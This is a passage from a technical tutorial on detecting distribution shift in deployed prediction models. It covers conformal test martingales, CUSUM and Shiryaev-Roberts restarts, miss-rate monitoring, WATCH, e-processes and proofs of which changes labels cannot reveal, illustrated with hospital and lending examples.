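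One simple bet is $f(p)=1.5-p$, which increases the wealth when p-values are small, meaning the new errors are unusually large. P-values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 multiply the wealth by 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7, so it goes from 1 to about 1.18. If the p-values are uniform, the expected multiplier is 1, so the wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the false alarms. For any threshold $c>1$, if the data are exchangeable,

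$$P(W_n\ge c\ \text{for some } n)\le \frac{1}{c}.$$

Unlike an ordinary test repeated daily, a martingale with a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, however long the system runs. To see why, suppose the bettor starts with 1 and stops playing on reaching 100. The game is fair, so expected wealth stays at 1. If the bettor had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, expected wealth would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

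Suppose that, after a change, every new error is larger than the median calibration error, so that the p-values fall uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

$$2\int_0^{0.5}\ln(1.5-p)\,dp\approx 0.216$$

per patient. Since $\ln 100\approx 4.61$, a bettor who starts from 1 passes 100 after about 22 patients.

Someone who knows exactly how the change will affect the p-values can make a better bet. Vovk shows that the expected logarithm of wealth grows fastest when the betting function equals the true density of the p-values, a rule known as Kelly betting. After the change, the density here is 2 below 0.5 and 0 above it, so the wealth doubles with every patient and passes 100 after seven. But this bet loses everything at the first p-value above 0.5, and before the change half of all p-values are above 0.5.

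Since operators rarely know what the change will look like, practical martingales spread their money over several bets. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the Simple Jumper, which has three accounts. One bets on small p-values with $1.5-p$, one bets on large p-values with $0.5+p$, and one does not bet. At each step, the Simple Jumper pools 1% of the money and divides it equally among the accounts, so that some money is always available if the change reverses direction.

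The operator still chooses which kinds of change the bettor can exploit. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) points out that the Simple Jumper responds only to a change in the mean of the p-values. Suppose the score is the signed error, actual minus predicted stay, and the errors spread out equally in both directions. P-values near 0 and 1 become more common, but their mean stays near 0.5, so the Simple Jumper's straight-line bets gain nothing on average. The paper proposes curved betting functions for such cases. The operator can instead use the absolute error as the score. If normally distributed errors then double in spread, the mean p-value falls from 0.5 to about 0.3, which the Simple Jumper can exploit. No betting function helps against a change that leaves the p-values uniform.

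The score also affects how quickly a test detects a change. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the test data to red wines. With a neural network, the median delay before an alarm at 100 was 55 wines for the signed error and 88 for the absolute error. With a support vector model, the delays were 156 and 720. The fastest alarm, after a median of 29 wines, came from a score that ignored the quality ratings and measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the training data. This score reliably detected that the wines were different, but did not show whether the predictions had become worse.

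### Wealth lost before the change

A typical bettor loses money in a fair game, and expected wealth stays at 1 only because a few very lucky bettors become extremely rich. If nothing has changed, the bet $1.5-p$ lowers the logarithm of wealth by about 0.045 per patient on average. In Vovk's example with 9,298 handwritten postal digits, a martingale ended at about $5\times 10^{18}$ on the digits in their original order, but at 0.014 on the same digits in random order.

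These losses delay detection, and the delay grows the longer the system has worked well. After 1,000 patients with no change, a bettor who always used $1.5-p$ would typically have about $10^{-20}$ left. If the p-values then fell below 0.5 as in the example above, reaching 100 would take about 230 patients instead of 22. After 10,000 patients with no change, it would take about 2,100.

One remedy is to let the bettor restart. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954, compares current wealth with the lowest earlier wealth and raises an alarm when

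$$\max_{i<n}\frac{W_n}{W_i}\ge c.$$

This is equivalent to resetting the bettor's stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With $c=10{,}000$, the bettor in the example needs about 43 patients after the change, regardless of how much time passed before it.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure replaces the maximum with a sum. It is as if a new bettor joined with a stake of 1 at every step and all the bettors pooled their winnings. After $n$ steps they have put in $n$, so in a fair game their expected wealth is $n$. The procedure raises an alarm when the pool reaches $c$, so the expected number of steps before a false alarm is at least $c$. CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts with the same threshold, so the bound applies to it too.

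Ville's bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm does not apply to these procedures. If they run long enough, they will raise one, and when it comes varies widely. In simulations without a change, Vovk and colleagues set the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold to one million. The mean time to a false alarm was about 1.1 million cases, but a quarter of the alarms came before case 320,000.

Restarts matter little if the change comes early. In the wine experiment, with 1,000 cases before the change, the median delays for one of the models were 70 wines with Ville's rule at a threshold of 100, 68 with CUSUM at 10,000 and 64 with Shiryaev–Roberts at one million. The Simple Jumper's wealth typically falls by a factor of about 50 over 1,000 uneventful cases, so it had to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100, close to the growth CUSUM required. After 100,000 uneventful cases, it would have fallen by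 a factor of about $10^{172}$.

Vovk and colleagues therefore recommend both kinds of rule. They split the training data into three parts and run three martingales, each using a different part for calibration. In one version, the operator retrains the model when two of the three martingales exceed 100 or when two of the three CUSUM statistics exceed a much higher threshold. The chance of a false alarm during the model's planned lifetime of one million cases is then at most 3%.

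Even with restarts, a test can stop gaining evidence after a change, because each new case joins the comparison group. As the new errors accumulate there, they become normal and the p-values drift back towards uniform. Vovk and colleagues saw some of their martingales stop growing for this reason. A martingale that has not reached the threshold by then may never reach it, even though the intervals from the original calibration set still miss the true value too often.

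### Tracking the miss rate directly

A conformal test martingale tests exchangeability, so it can also raise an alarm when coverage has improved. If the hospital admits more planned patients, the errors become smaller, and a martingale that bets on large p-values will eventually grow. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that such alarms cause unnecessary retraining and delay. Their method tests whether a chosen measure of loss has risen by more than the operator will tolerate.

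For conformal intervals the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its average is the miss rate. The operator computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on the original miss rate from a separate set of labelled cases. After each new label, the operator updates a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the miss rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated increase. An ordinary confidence bound holds at one sample size fixed in advance, but $L_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, which holds at all times simultaneously. If $U$ and the confidence sequence each have a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

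The guarantee requires independent cases, but their distribution can keep changing. It therefore allows changes that a test of exchangeability is designed to detect. The method is available in MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, and needs at least some labelled data, according to the library's documentation. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use betting for a similar purpose, with wealth that grows when the model's losses exceed the permitted level.

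A test designed to ignore harmless changes can also miss real drops in coverage, because its bound on the original miss rate can be loose. Suppose 1,000 labelled cases had a miss rate of 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any distribution, then gives $U\approx 14.3\%$ at the 2.5% error level. Even with $\varepsilon=0$, the method would almost never detect a fall in coverage to 86%, no matter how many new labels arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that use the variance of the losses. They also allow a fixed limit, such as a 10% miss rate, which needs no estimate of the original rate.

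The other drawback is that the test detects late changes slowly, because it averages over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the miss rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and 20% from then on. After 100 more patients, the average is still below 11%, and it takes another 900 to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy similar to restarting, in which a new test begins at every time point and the first to reject raises the alarm. This detects late changes faster, but computation grows with the square of the number of cases.

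### How many labels an alarm takes

The following calculation gives a rough benchmark for the detection delay. Suppose an operator knows that coverage is 90% before a change and 80% after it, and sees only whether each interval missed. Misses are twice as likely after the change, so the best bet doubles the wealth after each miss and multiplies it by $0.8/0.9\approx 0.89$ otherwise. Before the change, the expected multiplier is $0.1\times 2+0.9\times 0.89=1$, so the bet is fair.

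If the miss rate rises from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

$$D=q_1\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}+(1-q_1)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

per label. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new miss rate from the old one. By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below one in twenty. The expected delay is therefore about $\ln 20/D$ labels.

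| Coverage after the change | Labels needed | At 10 labels a day | At one label a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 67 | 1 week | 1.3 years |
| 85% | about 245 | 3.5 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 88% | about 1,425 | 4.7 months | 27 years |

Halving a small loss of coverage roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. The figures are averages, and individual delays vary widely. When coverage falls to 80%, the standard deviation of the delay is about 60 labels, almost as large as the mean.

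Most operators will need more labels than this, because the calculation assumes that they know both miss rates and that the bettor has lost nothing before the change. Restarting with a threshold of 10,000 would raise the number of labels from 67 to about 207. Methods that must learn the new miss rate as they go are also slower, but they still raise an alarm sooner when the loss is larger. Shekhar and Ramdas, in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), prove this for one such method, whose expected delay depends inversely on how much the change increases the average loss.

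Tests that use the full p-values can do better than the benchmark because p-values show how large each error was, not just whether it fell outside the interval. In the earlier example, where the p-values fell uniformly between 0 and 0.5, a fifth of them were below 0.1, so coverage was also 80%. The bet $1.5-p$ would reach 20 after about 14 labels, compared with 67 for a bettor who sees only the misses.

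But the advantage depends on how coverage is lost. Suppose p-values below 0.1 become twice as common while the rest remain evenly spread. Coverage is again 80%, but $1.5-p$ now takes about 2,800 labels to reach 20, because its losses on ordinary cases nearly cancel its gains on misses. A bet with half the slope takes about 230, and counting misses still takes 67. An operator who cares only about coverage at one level may therefore do better by counting misses than by using the p-values.

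### Labels that are late or selective

When labels take months to arrive, the delay in detecting a change is the wait for the first labels from after the change plus the time to collect enough of them. Suppose a lender predicts losses on 100 new loans a month and learns each outcome after a year. If coverage falls to 80%, the first affected outcomes arrive after 12 months and the alarm comes about three weeks later. By then the lender has issued almost 1,300 loans with unreliable intervals. If coverage falls only to 88%, the alarm takes more than two years. A better test could shorten the collection period, but not the year-long wait for the first outcomes.

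The delay can also cause false alarms, because short stays produce the first labels. A martingale that takes patients in order of discharge tests a sequence that was never exchangeable, even if nothing has changed. The hospital can avoid this by taking patients in order of admission and waiting until everyone admitted in a given week has gone home. Vovk and colleagues warn more generally against violating exchangeability for irrelevant reasons, and suggest adding new cases in randomly shuffled batches.

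A hospital that counts misses does not always have to wait for discharge. If the interval for a patient ends at 7.4 days and the patient is still there on day 8, the interval has missed, whatever the final length of stay. By the time an interval's upper end has passed, the hospital therefore knows whether it missed. The martingale requires the exact score, which the hospital can compute only after discharge.

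Selective labels are a more serious problem, especially when the system's own output decides which cases get a label. Suppose a hospital uses prediction sets for an infection and tests only patients whose set includes "infected". Of every 1,000 patients, 200 get a set with both labels, which is always right, and the hospital tests them. The other 800 get the set "not infected" and no test. If 100 of them are infected, coverage is 90%. If a new strain raises that number to 200, coverage falls to 80%. The hospital's records show 100% coverage in both cases. The two-worlds argument applies in full to the untested patients, and more labels from tested patients cannot reveal the drop.

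Selection can also cause false alarms. If the hospital starts testing a different group of patients, the labelled cases change even though the population and its coverage stay the same.

A small random sample solves both problems. If the hospital tests 5% of all patients regardless of their prediction sets, collecting the 67 labels needed on average takes about 1,340 patients. If the testing probabilities are unequal but known, the hospital can weight each tested patient by one over that patient's probability of being tested, as long as every kind of patient has some chance of a test. Patients from rarely tested groups then get large weights, which makes the estimate noisier.

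Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to get more information from a small labelled sample. They use a second model to guess the labels of the unlabelled cases, and the labelled sample to correct that model's bias. Suppose the guessed labels give a miss rate of 14% among 2,000 unlabelled cases. Among 50 labelled cases, the guessed labels give 12%, but the true labels give 18%. The guesses seem to understate the miss rate by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%.

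Zhang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and that the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the second model is. They contrast this with monitors that use no labels, which need hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration. A poor second model can make the estimate noisier, so their method adjusts how much it relies on that model's guesses. The method still requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the cases in deployment. It can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but it cannot correct for a hospital that tests only some kinds of patients.

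### WATCH

Martingales react to harmless changes, and direct monitoring does not show why coverage fell. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that tries to adapt to changes in the inputs, raises an alarm if it cannot, and indicates the cause. The system runs two martingales in parallel.

One martingale tests only the inputs, with a score based on how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours. The main martingale uses the ordinary scores and so needs labels. At first it weights all earlier cases equally. When the wealth of the input martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate the density ratio. It then applies weighted conformal prediction to the intervals and calculates weighted p-values,

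$$p=\sum_i w_i\left[\mathbf 1\{S_i>S_{\text{new}}\}+\theta\,\mathbf 1\{S_i=S_{\text{new}}\}\right],$$

where the sum includes the new case and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If only the inputs have changed and the density ratio is right, the weighted p-values are uniform and the main bettor cannot expect to win. An alarm from the main martingale is therefore evidence that the labels given the inputs have changed or that the density ratio is wrong.

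| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis by WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change detected |
| High | Low | Covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The third diagnosis is the least reliable. If a new viral strain affects mainly older patients and also lengthens their stays, both martingales will rise and WATCH will attribute the change to the inputs, although the relation between inputs and labels has changed too. The diagnosis of concept shift is also only as reliable as the input martingale is at detecting a covariate shift.

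Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH's adaptation on data from a US survey of medical spending by shifting the sample towards younger and more educated people. Coverage of the ordinary intervals rose above 90%, and the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. On corrupted images of handwritten digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms against 25.4 for the ordinary martingale, but missed slightly more real changes, 2.9 against 2.4 on average. On mildly corrupted photographs, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms against 34.3, and 6.6 missed changes against 5.9.

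They also altered the labels in three datasets and compared how long WATCH and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took to detect the change. The table shows the average delay, counted in labelled cases, over 200 runs with weighted conformal intervals. The first two columns use rules that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The last two use restarts, with an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms.

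| Dataset | WATCH | Miss-rate test | WATCH with restarts | Miss-rate test with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH detected the change more than three times as fast as the miss-rate test on every dataset. With restarts, most of that advantage disappeared, and the miss-rate test was marginally faster on the bicycle data. WATCH with restarts still needed far less computing time, at under 1 second against about 82 seconds on the medical data. The ordinary martingale was as fast as WATCH in these tests, so the weights reduce unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection of concept shift. The miss-rate test also requires evidence that misses have increased, while a martingale needs only p-values that are not uniform.

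For the same reason, an alarm from WATCH does not always mean that coverage is too low. In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues used a classifier too simple to distinguish the old inputs from the new ones. The weights were therefore wrong, so coverage rose well above its target and WATCH raised an alarm. A more flexible classifier estimated the weights well enough to prevent the alarm.

The false-alarm guarantee is narrower than Prinster and colleagues first claimed. The first four versions of their paper stated that, with the right weights, weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data. The fifth version corrects this and adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that a new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order.

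The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. The third is 1 if the first two were 0 then 1, 0 if they were 1 then 0, and another fair flip if they were equal. With perfect weights, each p-value is uniform by itself. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third p-value averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who then uses $1.5-p$ multiplies their wealth by $1.5-5/12=13/12$ on average, an expected gain of 8.3% even though the null hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

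Prinster and colleagues note that their experiments are unaffected, because their null hypothesis assumes independent cases, which always satisfy bag sufficiency. During an influenza wave, the order of past patients can matter, and if it does, the guarantee fails.

To save computation, the version of WATCH that Prinster and colleagues implemented stops adding cases to the calibration set once it begins to adapt. The later p-values then all depend on the same calibration cases, so they are not independent. To restore the guarantee, Prinster and colleagues also assume that the calibration set is large enough for its scores to match the true distribution of scores exactly. They mention that one could instead draw a new calibration set for every case, but this would require far more labels. If the calibration set is small, an alarm may come from an unrepresentative calibration sample, and if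 the weights are estimated, it may come from an error in the density ratio. Either could be a good reason to recalibrate, but neither shows that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

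## Proofs of what tests with labels must miss

Labels let an operator detect changes that do not show up in the inputs. But even with a label for every case, some violations of exchangeability leave too little evidence for any test to detect them, and others do not change the p-values at all.

### Changes that leave too little evidence

No test can have power against every departure from exchangeability. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example like the following, but with coins instead of patients. Suppose a hospital starts recording whether each patient's length of stay falls outside its prediction interval. The chance of a miss is 10% for the first patient and rises to 20% for every later patient. The sequence is not exchangeable, because a miss is less likely for the first patient than for any other.

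If every patient, including the first, had a 20% chance of a miss, the sequence would be exchangeable, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm at most 5% of the time. The changed sequence differs from this exchangeable one only in the first patient, whose interval is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely to be right and half as likely to miss. Any event, including an alarm, is therefore at most 1.125 times as probable in the changed sequence. The test's power is at most 1.125 × 5%, or about 5.6%, even if the hospital collects labels forever.

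The hospital lacks evidence from before the change, and more labels from after it only make the estimate of the new miss rate more exact. With records of 99 patients from before the change instead of one, the power could be at most about 88%, because 99 patients with a 20% miss rate occasionally have as few misses as 99 patients with a 10% rate. Ramdas and colleagues likewise point out that, when a test looks for a single change, the cases before it may happen to resemble the cases after it.

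This limit applies to tests of exchangeability, which compare cases with each other. A monitor that compares the miss rate with a fixed threshold of 10% needs no cases from before the change. It could detect the 20% miss rate after about 67 labels, as calculated earlier.

### Why a bettor who sees every outcome cannot win

A conformal test martingale tracks the wealth of a bettor who bets on p-values. A bettor could instead bet on the outcomes themselves, seeing which earlier intervals missed and betting on whether the next one will. To limit false alarms in the same way, the bettor's expected wealth after the next case, given everything seen so far, must be no higher than the current wealth when the data are exchangeable. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no data, the wealth of such a bettor can never increase, whatever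 the data turn out to be (Theorem 17).

A short argument shows why. Suppose that, in the next bet, a miss multiplies the wealth by $a$ and a hit multiplies it by $b$. Independent cases with a constant miss rate $q$ are exchangeable whatever the value of $q$, so for every $q$ between 0 and 1 the bet must satisfy

$$qa+(1-q)b\le 1.$$

This forces $a\le 1$ as $q$ approaches 1 and $b\le 1$ as $q$ approaches 0, so neither outcome can make the bettor richer. Even if 10 misses in 100 patients make the bettor confident that the miss rate is about 10%, the bet must not be favourable at a miss rate of 50% either, because that rate with an extremely lucky start is also exchangeable.

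Ramdas and colleagues prove the theorem with a more general argument. They let the coin change after every toss, depending on the results so far, and show that every distribution of yes-or-no sequences can arise this way, either exactly or as a limit. A bet that is unfavourable or fair for every fixed coin remains so when the coins change, so the bettor can't expect to win under any distribution, including those the test was meant to detect.

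### Hiding the outcomes from the bettor

This theorem doesn't apply to conformal test martingales because the bettor sees only the p-values. Suppose the score is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the miss rate is a constant 10%, and the first patient was a hit. If the second patient is a miss, the second p-value is uniform between 0 and 0.5. If the second patient is a hit, the two scores are tied and the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The second p-value therefore averages 0.475 instead of 0.5. A bettor who knows that the first patient was a hit can place a bet that multiplies their money by $1.5-p$, and gains 2.5% on average even though the miss rate hasn't changed.

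The first p-value gives no such advantage, because with only one case it is just the random number that breaks ties. A bettor who sees only p-values therefore doesn't know whether the first patient was a hit, and the game is fair.

Ramdas and colleagues point out that the restriction also applies to the decision to stop the test. If an operator uses the raw errors to decide when to stop and report the wealth, the expected wealth at that moment may exceed 1. Raising an alarm only when the wealth reaches a fixed threshold avoids this problem, because that rule depends only on the p-values.

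### E-processes

The other way round the theorem is to use all the data but weaken the requirement on the wealth. An e-process is a sequence of nonnegative numbers $E_1,E_2,\dots$, each calculated from the data so far, such that

$$\mathbb E[E_\tau]\le 1$$

for every exchangeable distribution and every rule $\tau$ for deciding when to stop. The requirement concerns only the average as seen from the start. At some later point the expected value may be higher than the current value, which a supermartingale does not allow. Large values are still evidence against exchangeability, because the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

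Ramdas and colleagues construct e-processes as a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the data under a chosen alternative to exchangeability, and the denominator is the highest probability of the same data under any constant miss rate. In their simplest example, which uses coins, the alternative is a strictly alternating sequence. For the hospital, this would be hit, miss, hit, miss and so on.

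As long as the data follow this pattern, the numerator is 1. After four cases, the best-fitting constant miss rate is 50%, which gives the data a probability of 1/16, so $E_4=16$. After the fifth case, the best-fitting rate is 40% and

$$E_5=\frac{1}{0.4^2\times 0.6^3}\approx 28.9,$$

so an operator with a threshold of 20 raises an alarm. If the pattern breaks at any point, the e-process drops to zero and stays there.

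This is valid because the e-process equals the wealth of the poorest of a set of imaginary bettors, one for each possible miss rate. Each bettor assumes their rate is the true one and bets on alternation. The wealth of the bettor with the true rate is a martingale, and the e-process can never exceed it. This argument covers sequences of independent cases with a constant miss rate. It extends to all infinite exchangeable yes-or-no sequences because de Finetti's theorem shows that they are mixtures of such sequences.

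The same example shows how an e-process differs from a supermartingale. Suppose the true miss rate is 50% and the first patient is a hit, so that $E_1=1$. The next value is 4 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 2, so the bet is favourable from this point. But only a quarter of all sequences begin with a hit and then a miss, so the average of $E_2$ over all sequences is $4\times 1/4=1$.

A practical test needs a less specific alternative than strict alternation. Ramdas and colleagues average the numerator over all first-order Markov chains, in which the probability of each outcome depends on the previous one. A hospital's misses might follow such a pattern if they cluster during an influenza wave. The test will eventually detect any such dependence, provided the chain cannot get stuck on one outcome. When they applied it to 4,404 days of rainfall records from North London, it clearly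 rejected exchangeability.

But the same e-process shrinks to zero on a sequence that repeats two hits and two misses forever. A hit is followed by a miss as often as by another hit, so knowing only the previous outcome doesn't help predict the next. A test that uses the previous two outcomes would detect the pattern. Ramdas and colleagues show how to combine tests that use one previous outcome, two previous outcomes and so on, by dividing the initial stake among them. Even this combination cannot detect the change after the first patient, because there is too little evidence for any test.

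They also simulated a change from a 10% to a 40% frequency of ones after 5,000 cases. Although the e-process was designed for Markov chains, it exceeded $10^{20}$ by case 10,000. It grew because most of the ones came from the second half, so in the whole record a one was more likely to follow another one than to follow a zero. But if the new frequency continued, the older cases would make up a shrinking share of the record and the evidence would fall back towards zero. An operator who checked only the final value could miss the change. Ramdas and colleagues give a corrected version that never falls. It divides the highest value reached by roughly the square of that value's logarithm, which leaves about $10^{17}$ in this example.

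### Changes that leave the p-values uniform

Exchangeability makes p-values uniform, but p-values can also be uniform without it. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructs a large change of this kind for an input $X$ and a label $Y$ that jointly follow a normal distribution. Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ be their means, $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ their standard deviations, and $\rho$ their correlation. The best prediction of the label from an input $x$ is

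$$m(x)=\mu_Y+\rho\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X),$$

and the errors around it are normal with standard deviation $\sigma_Y\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, whatever the input. As the score, the paper uses the probability density of the label given the input before the change. In this example the density depends only on the size of the prediction error, so it ranks cases in the same way as the absolute error.

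Now suppose that the mean of $X$ increases by $a$ and the mean of $Y$ by $b$, while the standard deviations and the correlation stay the same. The best prediction becomes

$$\mu_Y+b+\rho\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X-a).$$

This differs from the old prediction by $b-\rho(\sigma_Y/\sigma_X)a$ for every input. If the difference is zero, the errors of the old model have the same distribution as before, and so do the scores. The change is therefore invisible to a conformal test martingale whenever

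$$b=\rho\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,a.$$

The means can thus move any distance along the line $y=m(x)$, which is the old regression line, without affecting the p-values.

Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 cases before and 10,000 after a change, with means starting at (0, 0), standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The invisible line is then $b=a/2$. In one simulation the means moved to (2, 2), which is not on the line. The old predictions were then too low by 1 on average, and the wealth of the Simple Jumper martingale rose above $10^{255}$. In the other the means moved further, to (20, 10), which is on the line. The old and new cases formed two separate clusters, but the p-values stayed uniform and the martingale never raised an alarm.

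Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the second change did not harm the predictions, since the intervals remained valid and as narrow as before. After the move to (2, 2), by contrast, 90% intervals calibrated before the change would cover only about 69% of new labels. He concludes that conformal test martingales detect only the violations of exchangeability that disturb the p-values and, by extension, the predictive guarantees.

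The move to (20, 10) is a covariate shift that doesn't affect coverage, because the errors are equally large for all inputs. The almost immediate alarm from an input monitor would therefore be a nuisance.

Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open when such changes exist for other scores, and suggests that they may be rare or impossible for most scores used in practice. But they are easy to construct for the absolute error. Suppose the length-of-stay model overestimates as often as it underestimates, and by the same amounts. After a new discharge policy, every patient stays longer than predicted, but the absolute errors have the same distribution as before. Coverage is still 90% and the p-values are still uniform, even though the hospital may be running out of beds. A martingale that uses the signed error would detect the change quickly, because every new error would be above the old median, as in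 the earlier example where the wealth passed 100 after about 22 patients.

An operator can combine several scores into one, or run a separate martingale for each score and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that a combined score may still miss some changes, and that dividing the rate makes each test less sensitive. He also warns that an attacker who knows the score and the original distribution might be able to design a change that escapes detection.

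### Average coverage can hide a loss in one group

Uniform p-values guarantee coverage only on average. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are planned admissions and half are emergencies, and the scores in both groups are uniform between 0 and 1. The hospital sets its margin at a score of 0.9. Planned stays then become more predictable, and emergency stays become less predictable.

| | Planned | Emergency | All patients |
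|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before the change | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Coverage before the change | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scores after the change | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Coverage after the change | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The scores are uniform within each range. Across all patients, they are uniform between 0 and 1 both before and after the change, so the p-values stay uniform and no bet on them can be expected to win. A test of the overall miss rate cannot detect the change either, because that rate is still 10%. But emergency patients now fall outside their intervals twice as often.

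A smaller group can lose even more coverage. If the group is a tenth of all patients, its scores could all move above 0.9 while everyone else's move below 0.9. Every interval in the group would then miss the true value, but average coverage across all patients would still be 90%.

The hospital could detect such a change by running a separate martingale for each group. The emergency patients' p-values would fall uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so a martingale using the bet $1.5-p$ would again reach 100 after about 22 emergency patients. To monitor ten groups with the same overall false-alarm rate, the hospital could raise each threshold to 1,000, and detection would then take about 32 patients from the affected group.

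Monitoring more groups therefore adds little delay if labels are plentiful. Knowing which groups to monitor is harder. If the patients whose stays become unpredictable share a genetic variant that nobody has tested for, the hospital can't separate them from the others.

### Rare groups are slow to show

Even when average coverage does fall, the change may be too small to detect in a reasonable time. Suppose that after some change the intervals miss every patient in a group that makes up 1% of the intake, while the miss rate for everyone else stays at 10%. The overall miss rate is then

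$$0.99\times 10\%+0.01\times 100\%=10.9\%.$$

An operator who knows both miss rates needs about 6,800 labels on average to detect this, by the earlier delay formula with a threshold of 20. At 10 labels a day, that is almost two years, during which about 68 patients from the group would get a wrong interval.

For a group ten times rarer, the overall miss rate rises to only 10.09%, and the alarm takes about 670,000 labels. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the group's size, so about ten times as many patients in the rarer group get a wrong interval before the alarm as in the larger group.

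These figures also assume that the original miss rate was exactly 10%. With 999 calibration cases, the intervals' coverage varies by about 1 percentage point from one calibration sample to another, which is more than the 0.9 points the hospital is trying to detect. The hospital would need about 10,000 calibration cases to reduce this variation to 0.3 points.

If the hospital knows which patients belong to the group, it can detect the problem much sooner. A bettor who bets everything on a miss for each patient in the group multiplies the wealth by 10 at each miss, and so passes the threshold of 20 after two patients from the group, or about 200 patients overall. Even if the hospital monitored 100 such groups and raised each threshold to 2,000, four misses would be enough. This bet is risky because a single correct interval reduces the wealth to zero. A more cautious bet would need a few more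 patients, but still far fewer than 6,800.

### Past coverage does not bind the next case

Labels describe only past cases, however many an operator has. Suppose two hospitals have had the same kinds of patients, the same errors and the same coverage up to today, but a new viral strain reaches one of them tonight. Their records so far have the same distribution, so by the two-worlds argument, their monitors are equally likely to have raised an alarm before the strain arrives.

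A thousand past intervals with 90% coverage are good evidence of coverage for tomorrow's patients if those patients resemble the earlier ones. But the monitor is supposed to test whether they do. Labels can therefore shorten the delay in detecting a change, but a monitor that relies only on them cannot warn before the first affected patients have received unreliable intervals.

### Testing whether only the inputs have changed

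Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the inputs if the distribution of labels given the inputs has stayed the same. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that, for continuous data, no useful test of this assumption exists unless the operator makes further assumptions, even with labelled cases from before and after the change.

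In their setting, the operator has a fixed number of independent labelled cases from each period. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in both periods, while the inputs themselves may have changed. The alternative $H_1$ is that the distribution of labels given inputs differs. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any test,

$$\sup_{H_0}P(\text{alarm})\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sup_{H_1}P(\text{alarm})\le\alpha,$$

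where each supremum is the highest alarm probability over all continuous distributions that satisfy the hypothesis. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% in every case where the null hypothesis is true, then its power is at most 5% in every case where it is false.

No change can be detected here, however large it is and however many labels the operator has, even if the inputs and labels are restricted to a bounded range. For tests of exchangeability, only some changes are impossible to detect.

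Lee and colleagues build on a result by Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any information about the other. For example, a patient's length of stay is conditionally independent of the period of admission given the inputs if patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of stays in both periods. Shah and Peters prove that when the third variable is continuous, no test of conditional independence can both limit false alarms and have useful power.

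Shah and Peters note that their theorem therefore also covers the comparison of two conditional distributions. Lee and colleagues argue that this step needs more care, because chance determines how many cases come from each period in the original theorem, whereas the two sample sizes are fixed here. They address this by showing that the random sample sizes would be close to their averages.

### A billion alternative explanations

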